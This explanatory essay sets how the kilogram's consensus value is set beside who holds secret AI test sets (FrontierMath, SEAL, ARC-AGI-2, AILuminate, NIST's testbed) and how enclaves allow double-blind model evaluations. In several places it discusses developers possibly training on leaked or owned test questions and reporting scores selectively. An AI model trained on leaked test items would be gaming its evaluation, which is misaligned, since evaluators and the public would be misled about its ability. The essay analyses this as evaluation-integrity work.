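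A laboratory that reduces its stated uncertainty also gains influence over the agreed value. NIST investigated the unexplained scatter in its results and cut its allowance for that scatter from 24.3 to 8.8 parts in a billion. Its total uncertainty fell by half between the second and third comparisons, and its share of the weighting in the agreed value rose from 8 to 23 per cent. Laboratories must publish their uncertainty budgets, so others can object to a figure that looks too small.

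### From three comparisons to one value

The consensus value is the plain average of the last three reference values. When the CCM started, it did not yet have three, so it filled the gaps with the Bureau's 2014 calibrations against the prototype, where the difference is zero by definition, and a pilot comparison from 2016. Stock and colleagues gave the pilot's result in 2022 as +12 µg. The three consensus values so far are:

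| In force from | Results averaged (µg) | Mean (µg) | Value adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | 0, +12, −18.8 | −2.3 | 1 kg − 2 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | +12, −18.8, −15.2 | −7.3 | 1 kg − 7 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | −18.8, −15.2, −10.7 | −14.9 | 1 kg − 12 µg |

Each adopted value is the prototype's current mass according to the combined experiments. That mass was exactly one kilogram for 130 years and is now officially 12 µg less, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

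The value fell in 2026 even though the newest comparison was closer to zero than the two before it. CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025) attributes the fall to the 2016 pilot dropping out of the average. Replacing the pilot's +12 µg with the newest comparison's −10.7 µg lowers the mean by about 7.6 µg.

The calculated mean of −14.9 µg would have changed the previous value by 7.9 µg. The CCM's rules allow it to limit any change to 5 µg, so it applied that limit and set the value at −12 µg. According to CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), the limit makes the value less sensitive to changes in the experiments and in the group of institutes taking part. National institutes benefit when the value changes slowly because they have to pass every change on to their own standards and certificates.

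The drawback is that the official value lags behind the measurements, so calibrations based on the 2026 value come out about 3 µg higher than the average of the three comparisons implies. The CCM published both figures, so anyone can see the difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty of 20 µg. The difference may shrink without any further change to the official value. For example, if the next comparison gave −10.7 µg again, the new mean would be −12.2 µg.

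A large shift would take longer to be fully reflected in the official value. Suppose that all future comparisons came out 20 µg lower than all the earlier ones. The three-comparison mean would be 6.7 µg lower after the first comparison, 13.3 µg lower after the second, and 20 µg lower after the third. If the CCM applied the limit every time, the official value would fall by 5 µg per comparison and reach the new level at the fourth. With a comparison every three years, calibrations would be known to be somewhat off for three more years.

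The CCM also chose the uncertainty of 20 µg instead of calculating it. The usual formula gives only 4.7 µg for the mean of the three comparisons. In its 2019 rules, the CCM describes the consensus value as a stand-in for a realization experiment, and says its uncertainty should be that of a typical good experiment. The CCM introduced the value because laboratories' results disagreed, and it did not want averaging to make the kilogram look better known than it was.

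### A correction instead of a recalibration

The comparisons took place years apart, with different participants and rebuilt instruments, so averaging their results requires a common reference. The Bureau's working standards can serve as that reference because the Bureau tracks their drift through its tiers of use. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty this introduces at 5 µg for 2019 to 2025.

The consensus value is therefore an offset from the Bureau's as-maintained mass unit. That unit has to be stable, but it need not be accurate for comparing laboratories with one another, because any error in it cancels out when one laboratory's result is subtracted from another's. AI evaluators could use a reference model with frozen weights in much the same way, running it on each new test set to see whether the questions have become harder.

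Because the value is an offset, institutes can adopt it by subtraction, without sending their prototypes to the Bureau. Suppose the Bureau certified a national prototype at 1 kg + 100 µg under the old definition. Its owner now takes its mass to be 1 kg + 88 µg. If the owner had already adopted the 2023 value, it had 1 kg + 93 µg on file and subtracts another 5 µg.

NIST likewise advises the most accurate American calibration laboratories to either have their standards recalibrated or adjust the values they report. Laboratories doing less demanding work may leave their values unchanged and include the difference in their uncertainty budgets.

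### The gap between Canada and Germany

The CCM intends to stop using the consensus value once the laboratories' measurements agree. The main obstacle has been a disagreement between two of the most precise laboratories: Canada's NRC, which uses a Kibble balance, and Germany's PTB, which uses silicon spheres.

| Comparison | NRC (µg) | PTB (µg) | Gap (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −3.4 | −39.9 | 36 |
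| 2021 | +3.8 | −46.3 | 50 |
| 2024 | +9.5 | −18.5 | 28 |

In the first two comparisons, these laboratories together had more than 70 per cent of the weighting, so the reference value was largely an average of two inconsistent results. In 2021 the gap between them was 2.8 times its standard uncertainty. By 2024 it had fallen to 1.6 times, which could easily be due to chance.

Much of the improvement came from PTB correcting its own mistake. In 2023 the CCM had asked institutes to investigate their disagreements directly, and PTB reviewed every step of its method. PTB measures the layer on its spheres with X-rays, and it found that its software had been overestimating the background signal and so underestimating the oxygen on the surface. The correction added about 14 µg to the mass of the layer, which explains about half of the 28 µg rise in PTB's result between 2021 and 2024. Canada's result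 also rose, by 6 µg, which kept the gap from closing further.

Stock and colleagues say that the same problem affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021, but the CCM used the reference values from those years as published. PTB had 34 per cent of the weight in 2019 and 27 per cent in 2021. If its results were 14 µg too low both times, a rough calculation puts the correct reference values at about −14.0 and −11.4 µg instead of −18.8 and −15.2. Averaged with −10.7, they give −12.0 µg, the same value that the 5 µg limit produced. The match is partly luck, but such errors are a good reason to have a limit. The episode also supports the CCM's choice of 20 µg, since one laboratory's mistake had moved the average by nearly 3 µg without anyone noticing.

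PTB had also measured an unfamiliar sphere alongside Japan's institute, and the two agreed well on its volume and surface layer. The comparison could not test the spacing between silicon atoms, because both rely on the same measurement of it, made at Italy's institute, INRIM. If that figure were wrong, every silicon-sphere result would be wrong in the same direction, just as NIST's three cylinders had all seemed to gain mass together. Stuart Davidson, who chairs the CCM's task group on the consensus value, agreed at the 2025 meeting that this was a potential single point of failure. INRIM and PTB have begun working together to measure the spacing again with a new apparatus. PTB also has a smaller problem, whose cause its staff have not found. The two weights it sent to Sèvres gave results 14.5 µg apart, after similar differences in 2019 and 2021.

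### What happens after the 2027 comparison

The CCM has approved a fourth comparison for 2027. Its 2019 rules set four conditions for moving to independent calibrations:

- At least five experiments, each with an uncertainty of 40 µg or less, agree with the reference value and give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons.
- At least three of these have uncertainties of 20 µg or less.
- The group includes both methods, or two others that are equally independent.
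- The consensus value is within 5 µg of the latest reference value.

The last condition already holds, because −12 and −10.7 are only 1.3 µg apart. The second is harder to meet, because only Canada, the United States and Germany achieved 20 µg in 2024, with Japan just missing at 21 µg. The CCM therefore needs all three to agree with the reference value. The results as a whole comfortably passed the consistency test, but Canada's is borderline. It lay 20.2 µg above the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty (two standard uncertainties) of 19.8 µg.

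Davidson, speaking from preliminary results, told the 2025 meeting that all the conditions would be met if the laboratories still agreed in 2027, but he declined to give a date for the change. Martin Milton, then the Bureau's director, also thought at least one more comparison would be needed.

The CCM has not decided what would follow. Davidson (2025), in *Report of the CCM Working Group on Mass (inc. CCM-TGPfD-kg)*, lists three options. Institutes could calibrate from their own experiments, each with its own uncertainty. The Bureau could instead keep supplying an international average, with either the present uncertainty of 20 µg or the calculated uncertainty of the latest reference value, which is below 10 µg.

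The first option is closest to what the new definition was meant to allow, but many users would get less accurate calibrations. Seven of the ten experiments in 2024 had uncertainties above 20 µg, so most of the institutes running them can offer better calibrations today by using the consensus value. An average with an uncertainty below 10 µg is the most attractive option in theory, but it assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent and that each laboratory has estimated its own correctly. PTB's mistake and the shared silicon measurement are both reasons to doubt this. Keeping the average's uncertainty at 20 µg seems safest, although the result would be very similar to the consensus value that the CCM had meant to retire.

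Countries without their own experiment will still depend on the Bureau under any of these options, and most of them will use old cylinders. Stock reported in 2025 that the Bureau had decided to stop making new platinum-iridium prototypes, after the price of the alloy for one kilogram reached about €80,000.

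## Who holds held-out AI evaluation sets today?

Research groups, data vendors, nonprofits, an industry consortium and, since July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology all hold their own sets of questions for testing AI models. No treaty decides who may keep these sets, and the holders either wrote the rules themselves or negotiated them with a sponsor.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

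Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, holds FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, and a typical one takes an expert hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A program can check every answer, and reviewers looked for problems that a model could solve by guessing. At the launch in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems.

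OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not announce this at the launch. Epoch set out the terms two months later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read them and their solutions. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

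Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the announcement of o3, an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public when OpenAI announced o3's record score on the test. OpenAI had run that evaluation itself. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was the sponsor, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them this.

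Epoch's remedy was a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the statements, and called for a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. The objection is sound, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems. Withholding the solutions makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, though no public evidence shows that OpenAI did either.

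For Tier 4, a later and harder group of problems, Epoch withheld some problems entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Private problems | OpenAI has the statement | OpenAI has the solution | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
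| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had helped its model, the model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did in Tiers 1–3, by ten points. But only 53 of those problems are held out, so the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points and could easily be due to chance. In Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems that OpenAI could not see. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the hidden Tier 4 problems, solving 50 per cent of them and 18 per cent of the others (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

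The hidden Tier 4 problems may be easier. Epoch could check this against other companies' models, which have had no special access to either group. If a rival's model also scored 30 points higher on the hidden problems, the gap would reflect their difficulty. If the rival's gap were 50 points, OpenAI's smaller gap would suggest that access had helped its model on the other problems.

### How the questions leave the vault

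Epoch usually tests a model through its developer's API, the interface that lets outside programs send prompts to the model. The problem statements therefore pass through the developer's servers, and their secrecy depends on what the developer does with its logs. Even the 20 Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI reached its servers when Epoch tested OpenAI's models. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

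Epoch AI has sometimes avoided testing models on their developers' servers. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on another company's servers for data security, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Those servers failed so often that Epoch tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which made the score less precise. Nobody outside a company can move its model to other servers if the weights are secret. A double-blind pilot in August 2026 was an attempt to solve this problem by hiding the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

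Secrecy also doesn't protect a set from answers that are already public. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

### Errors in two fifths of the problems

In 2024, Epoch AI had a random sample of its FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about one in 20 contained an error, a rate it compared to that of ImageNet, a public set of labelled images. That estimate was far too low. By May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

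Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June, after human reviewers had gone through the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

Such errors limit how high a model can score. If the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores about 67 per cent. Someone who saw scores level off near that figure might conclude that the models had reached the limit of their ability. These errors need not change the models' ranking, since every model loses points on the same problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

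In January 2026 Epoch corrected a smaller mistake, in the wording of one of its few public problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but their answers didn't match the key and were marked wrong. Anyone could have found this mistake by working through the problem, but only Epoch, its reviewers and OpenAI could check the private problems.

### A vendor, a nonprofit and a consortium

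Scale AI, a commercial curator, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. In 2024 it launched its SEAL leaderboards, using prompts that it pays its own experts to write. It publishes scores and describes its methods but keeps most of the prompts private. Scale tests commercial models through APIs, which risks leaking the prompts, so it made a rule that a model could enter a leaderboard only the first time its developer encountered them. In 2025 Meta, which also builds models, bought 49 per cent of the company.

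ARC Prize is a nonprofit that relies on donations. Its puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, it made public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, so developers' servers receive those puzzles. It reserves the private set for a contest in which entrants submit their code and Kaggle, Google's contest platform, runs it without an internet connection. The BIPM similarly spares its best cylinders by using others for everyday work. ARC Prize also tested the puzzles on people and kept only those that at least two of them had solved within two attempts, which guards against puzzles with no sensible answer.

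MLCommons is an industry consortium whose members include Google and Nvidia. Its AILuminate test, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives a dangerous response, for example to a request for help with a violent crime. The consortium hired contractors to write 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practise on and half hidden for official grading. Other AI models judge the responses, and MLCommons publishes a grade from "poor" to "excellent". Its members have to agree on the method, which makes it hard for one company to bias the test in its own favour, though they might still agree on a test that suits them all.

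### NIST's sequestered testbed

NIST, a national metrology institute, holds secret test data through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The program belongs to the Technology Test and Evaluation Division in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and is not run by the staff who look after K20, the US national prototype kilogram. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a "neutral 3rd party" that can host data the owners do not want to publish. The testbed is sequestered, meaning NIST keeps the data in a closed environment and tests the models there.

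Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, it learns how well the top models do that task, without having to build a test system. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data. In the FAQ of *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST commits to protecting both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

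In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. Any organisation that accepts the participation agreement and the evaluation rules may submit a model that works with NIST's interface.

According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the institute posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. Otherwise, developers could choose which scores to show. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of two points. The highest score will be about three points too high on average. If all ten scores are public, readers can see that the highest was partly luck.

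AITE began with three tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

| Test | Size | The model's task | Where the correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Dot Control | 641 images | Give the probabilities that a measurement shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot | A physics-based algorithm, with a visual check by four experts |
| Human Genome Variant Curation | 10,000 images with text | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | DNA assembled with several sequencing technologies, with expert spot checks |
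| Public Safety Visual Event Recognition | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether the frames show a public safety event | People who watched the scripted videos |

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps individual electrons, and researchers have to tune each device by adjusting voltages. NIST (2026) scores this test by mean squared error, so a perfect model scores zero. If an image shows a single dot and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 for no dot, 0.7 for a single dot and 0.1 for a double dot, its error is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²)/3, or about 0.05.

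For the genome test, NIST (2026) averages the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. NIST assembled the images in April 2026 and picked difficult regions of the genome. In its specification, NIST does not identify whose DNA the images show. If the DNA came from one of the reference genomes that NIST has published for other laboratories, a model might have been trained on the underlying data even though the images are new. Angulo and colleagues' derivative contamination works the same way.

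NIST scheduled the launch for July 2026 and the start of testing for August. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, which did worse than blind guessing on two tests. On the quantum-dot test its error was 0.27, while a model that ignored the images and always answered one third for each of the three values could not do worse than 0.22. On the genome test its average error rate was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the genome result, because with 10,000 items NIST's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.549 to 0.572. The images may have misled the model systematically, or there may be a fault in how NIST recorded the answers, but only someone with access to the items can find out.

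The public-safety score raises another question. NIST (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times that of a missed event and assumes that events occur 1 per cent of the time. With these figures, the score is

miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate.

There are only 3,000 trials, so a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.0688, so it must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7 per cent of the events, unless NIST used different costs from the ones it published. The published costs are surprising for an emergency service, which would normally rather check a false alarm than miss a fire. If NIST had meant a miss to cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, the multiplier on false alarms would be about 5 instead of 1,980. Anyone can raise this question because NIST published its formula, but settling it requires the model's answers.

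NIST says the first of the programme's four phases is for practising working with outside organisations. It has set no dates for the later phases, in which it hopes to run hundreds of tests automatically. For now, it warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

AITE also depends on its data providers to keep datasets secret, because a provider knows its own questions and can keep a copy that might not be stored securely. If an AI developer supplied a dataset and then entered a model, the model would be tested on questions its developer already knew. NIST will need to prevent this or at least mark such results clearly.

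### What NIST and LNE have done before

NIST has run tests on held-out data for years. In a 2019 evaluation of software that recognises activities in video, such as a person opening a car boot, it invited participants to submit programs for it to run on its own hardware. It used footage withheld from participants and posted the scores on a public leaderboard (NIST, 2019).

NIST's face recognition tests are a longer and more important precedent. It has tested commercial systems since 2000 and has accepted submissions continuously since 2017. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on millions of photographs, including visa and police pictures, which the developers never receive. In December 2019 it compared error rates across demographic groups this way, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and more than 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches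 differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST kept the photographs private, but its report named the developers and gave results for each algorithm. A government custodian can evidently keep a large test set secret for years and still publish findings that embarrass the companies taking part.

This success may not extend to the most capable AI models. A face recognition algorithm is small enough for NIST to run on ordinary servers, but a leading language model needs a cluster of expensive chips. The model's weights may also be its developer's most valuable secret, though developers whose weights are already public risk much less by submitting them.

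France's national metrology institute, LNE, has evaluated AI systems since 2008, starting with speech and language processing. Since 2021 it has also certified the processes that companies use to develop AI. So NIST is not the only metrology institute able to do such work. But LNE does much of it for paying clients, and outsiders can judge that work less easily than NIST's public results.

### The case against private curators

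*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that private evaluators bring new risks even if they reduce contamination. One is a conflict of interest, because the evaluators' clients are often the companies whose models they rank. An evaluator that depends on a few large clients has reason to avoid upsetting them, and when the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether it chose ones that suit a client's model.

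According to the post, results can also be biased without bad intentions. Curators use expert annotators to judge answers and may sell training data that reflects the same experts' preferences. For example, two equally good models, one trained on such data, might each give the clearly better answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, with the other 40 close. If the judges prefer the style they helped to teach in 30 of those 40, the model trained on it wins by 60 to 40. FrontierMath avoids this problem because a program checks its answers, but many tests of writing or advice need a judge.

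The usual defence of private tests is that public ones are worse. ICLR, describing a 2026 discussion session, points out that public questions routinely end up in developers' training data, and that laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks and report the results selectively. Checking whether models do better on public questions than on comparable unseen ones requires fresh, private questions, so in 2024 Scale's own researchers commissioned about 1,000 problems to match a public set of school arithmetic questions. They found some evidence of a gap. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well on both.

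The session's organisers overstate their case when they call contamination "impossible by design" for a model that has never seen the benchmark. A private test stops being unseen once the evaluator sends it through a developer's API, and a model can find the answer to a private question in an old preprint. Continually refreshing the questions, as the organisers propose, would help with the first problem but not the second.

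Conflicts of interest are easier to deal with than the critics imply, because they come from the custodian's business, not from secrecy. A custodian can refuse to sell training data, or at least disclose its contracts and publish every result. When xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish the results, and reported a Tier 4 score of 2 per cent. Epoch also sells access to the programs that check solutions to *FrontierMath*'s later collection of unsolved problems, and promises to grant access uniformly and to give no one exclusive access. These terms are better than those of 2024, although Epoch still depends on money from the companies it evaluates.

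Hidden errors are the harder problem. Epoch found the errors in its set itself, corrected them and published the numbers, but this took 19 months from the launch. During that time, people quoted the set's scores as a measure of how well AI could do mathematics. A public set would probably have had more of its errors reported sooner, but it would probably also have leaked into training data.

An outside auditor who may read the questions but has no model to sell would avoid much of this trade-off. Epoch needs OpenAI's permission to appoint one for the problems that OpenAI commissioned. Custodians of AI tests mostly supervise themselves, whereas the Bureau's director at Sèvres may enter the vault only when a member of the supervising Committee is present.

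| Custodian | Independence from developers | Secrecy of the questions | Openness to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI paid for the problems and owns the 300 it first commissioned | OpenAI has most of them; API tests show others to developers | 12 public problems, test code and a list of corrections |
| Scale AI (SEAL) | Sells data to developers; Meta owns 49% | Private, but API tests show prompts to developers | Scores and methods |
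| ARC Prize (ARC-AGI-2) | Nonprofit with donors | Private set stays offline; API tests show the semi-private set to developers | Public puzzles of the same kind and results of trials with people |
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Developers are among its members | 12,000 hidden prompts | Practice prompts, grading method and grades |
| NIST (AITE) | Government institute | Closed environment, but data providers know their own questions | Test specifications, formulas and all scores with names |

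## Can a model be tested without its developer seeing the questions?

To test a model, an evaluator has to give it the full text of each question. For most leading commercial models, that text goes to a server the developer controls, so locking the questions away protects them only until they are used. By contrast, when the Bureau weighed K20 at Sèvres, its staff learned the cylinder's mass, but nobody could have made a second K20 from the reading.

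Researchers have given developers many test questions, mostly by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which Balloccu and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the papers they reviewed may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers who wrote those papers had used services whose terms did not rule out training on what users typed. By the survey's count, they sent about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

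Some developers now offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that this is enough, because it is unclear whether developers apply it to outside evaluations or whether an evaluator could check. Some custodians therefore keep their best questions off developers' servers. For example, the ARC-AGI-2 score in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) comes from ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, not its private ones.

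Prompts can also leak against a provider's wishes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing made-up secrets and watched for anyone trying to use them. Someone did try to use some of the secrets, and OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers. Leaked test questions are harder to detect. Moore could see when someone used a fake secret, but a model trained on a leaked question may only score slightly higher.

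### What each side wants to hide

Evaluators could avoid developers' servers by running the models themselves, but developers have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. If the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private, they have a mutual privacy problem.

*P*ₘ usually includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. *P*ₑ includes the questions. The test can work without the developer reading them, but the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling the model securely. The simplest way to check this is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the questions.

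### Five ways of arranging trust

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built a platform that lets the owners of models and question sets choose among five arrangements:

| Whom the parties trust | Where the model runs | What the developer learns | What the set's owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's servers | The questions | The model's answers |
| The set's owner | The owner's computers | The result | The whole model, which is already public |
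| A third party | The third party's computers | The result | The result |
| Hardware | A protected machine that neither side can look into | The result | The result |
| Cryptography | Two machines, one for each side, that exchange scrambled data | The result | The result and the model's architecture |

NIST's testbed follows the third arrangement, in which the third party holds both secrets. The last two do not require anyone to hold both.

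The cryptographic option, secure multi-party computation, lets two parties calculate a result from numbers they keep secret from each other. Suppose the evaluator's number is 12, the developer's is 5, and they want only the sum. The evaluator splits 12 into 40 and −28 and sends the developer the −28. The developer splits 5 into 90 and −85 and sends the evaluator the 90. The evaluator adds 40 and 90 to get 130, the developer adds −28 and −85 to get −113, and the two totals add up to 17. Each has seen only a random-looking piece of the other's number. However, an evaluator who put in 12 and sees a total of 17 can work out that the developer put in 5. Like the hardware option, the method hides everything except what can be worked out from the result.

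Running a language model this way takes an enormous number of such steps. Rajore and colleagues timed the options with Llama 2 7B, a small public model from Meta, on a set of 5,153 items. At the speeds they measured, the whole set would take 273 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, 276 seconds on protected hardware and about 17½ hours with cryptography. The cryptographic version would also send about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines, or 39 gigabytes per item. Their system relied on both sides following the protocol honestly, although other systems don't have to. Rajore and colleagues call this amount of time and data tractable. That may be fair for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the leading models are far larger.

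Protected hardware added 1 per cent to the running time. It added about 18 per cent for BERT, a much smaller model, so the relative overhead seems to fall as models grow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures, with an overhead below 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

### How confidential computing works

The operator of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. A company that rents a machine from a cloud provider therefore has to trust the provider not to look at its data and to run the program it asked for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these concerns privacy and veracity. Confidential computing addresses both with a secure enclave, a part of the computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine and from its operator.

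The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

To establish veracity, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the file changes. The chip signs these fingerprints with a second key, derived from its secret numbers, and the manufacturer vouches for that key in a published certificate. The signed report is called an attestation. Before sending any data, a user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The user also supplies a new random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

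Users have to know which software a fingerprint belongs to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compare the fingerprints. Users can also leave the rebuilding to an auditor, and one honest rebuilder who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

The attestation is similar to the traceability of a weight. Each layer of software is checked before it runs, and the chain ends at a reference that everyone accepts, here the manufacturer's key. In both cases, a complete chain does not rule out mistakes. A program that sends the questions to the developer can still have a valid attestation, because the attestation only confirms which program is running. The parties therefore have to examine the code as well as its fingerprint.

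### The double-blind method step by step

The code is hard to examine when both sides want to hide parts of it. The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's code might show how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list. The list includes basic operations such as adding two tables of numbers, but nothing that could send data out of the enclave. A program checks that the hidden code uses only these functions, so the evaluator can be confident that it will not leak the questions, even without knowing what the code does.

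An evaluation then goes as follows:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, which accepts prompts in the same format as the real model. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test.
2. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. They also upload their code, with the sensitive parts blacked out.
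4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, much as the vault at Sèvres opens only with three keys.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. The results go to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

The choice of which results to release matters because those results leave the enclave. Suppose the developer receives only the total score on 1,000 right-or-wrong questions. There are 1,001 possible totals, so the score carries at most about 10 bits of information, roughly enough to encode one character of text. A list of which questions the model got wrong would carry up to 1,000 bits. A developer can also learn more by collecting many total scores.

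### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that manages the exchange. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran a test, and MLCommons provided the prompts for AVERI's test.

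The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud, with Intel's technology protecting the main memory. AVERI took its prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons' test for dangerous responses. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

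According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses to their prompts and graded them. This is a clear improvement on MLCommons' usual practice of sending prompts through vendors' interfaces, as it did for the models labelled "(API)" in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An API run would have used up the reserve prompts, but MLCommons can use them again if the enclave worked.

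Trask and colleagues report no scores, no number of prompts and no costs. Their figure for overhead, less than 5 per cent, comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot. They say the main burden was the work of lawyers drawing up agreements and engineers reviewing code. The pilot shows that a company and an outside evaluator can agree to such a test and carry it out, but not whether secrecy changed the model's score. Testing that would require giving the same model comparable public and secret prompts.

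"Frontier-class" is also generous. Google had published results for Gemini 3.5 Flash three months earlier, and "Lite" models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their family. A model that fits on one processor is much easier to protect than one spread across a cluster of processors, and Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns of a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and working commercial systems.

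Still, the partners had made a lot of progress in two years. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used the same approach to test GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave, not that an enclave removes the need for trust. This is less reassuring when the cloud provider isn't neutral. In the pilot, the provider was Google, which was also the developer the evaluators were hiding their questions from.

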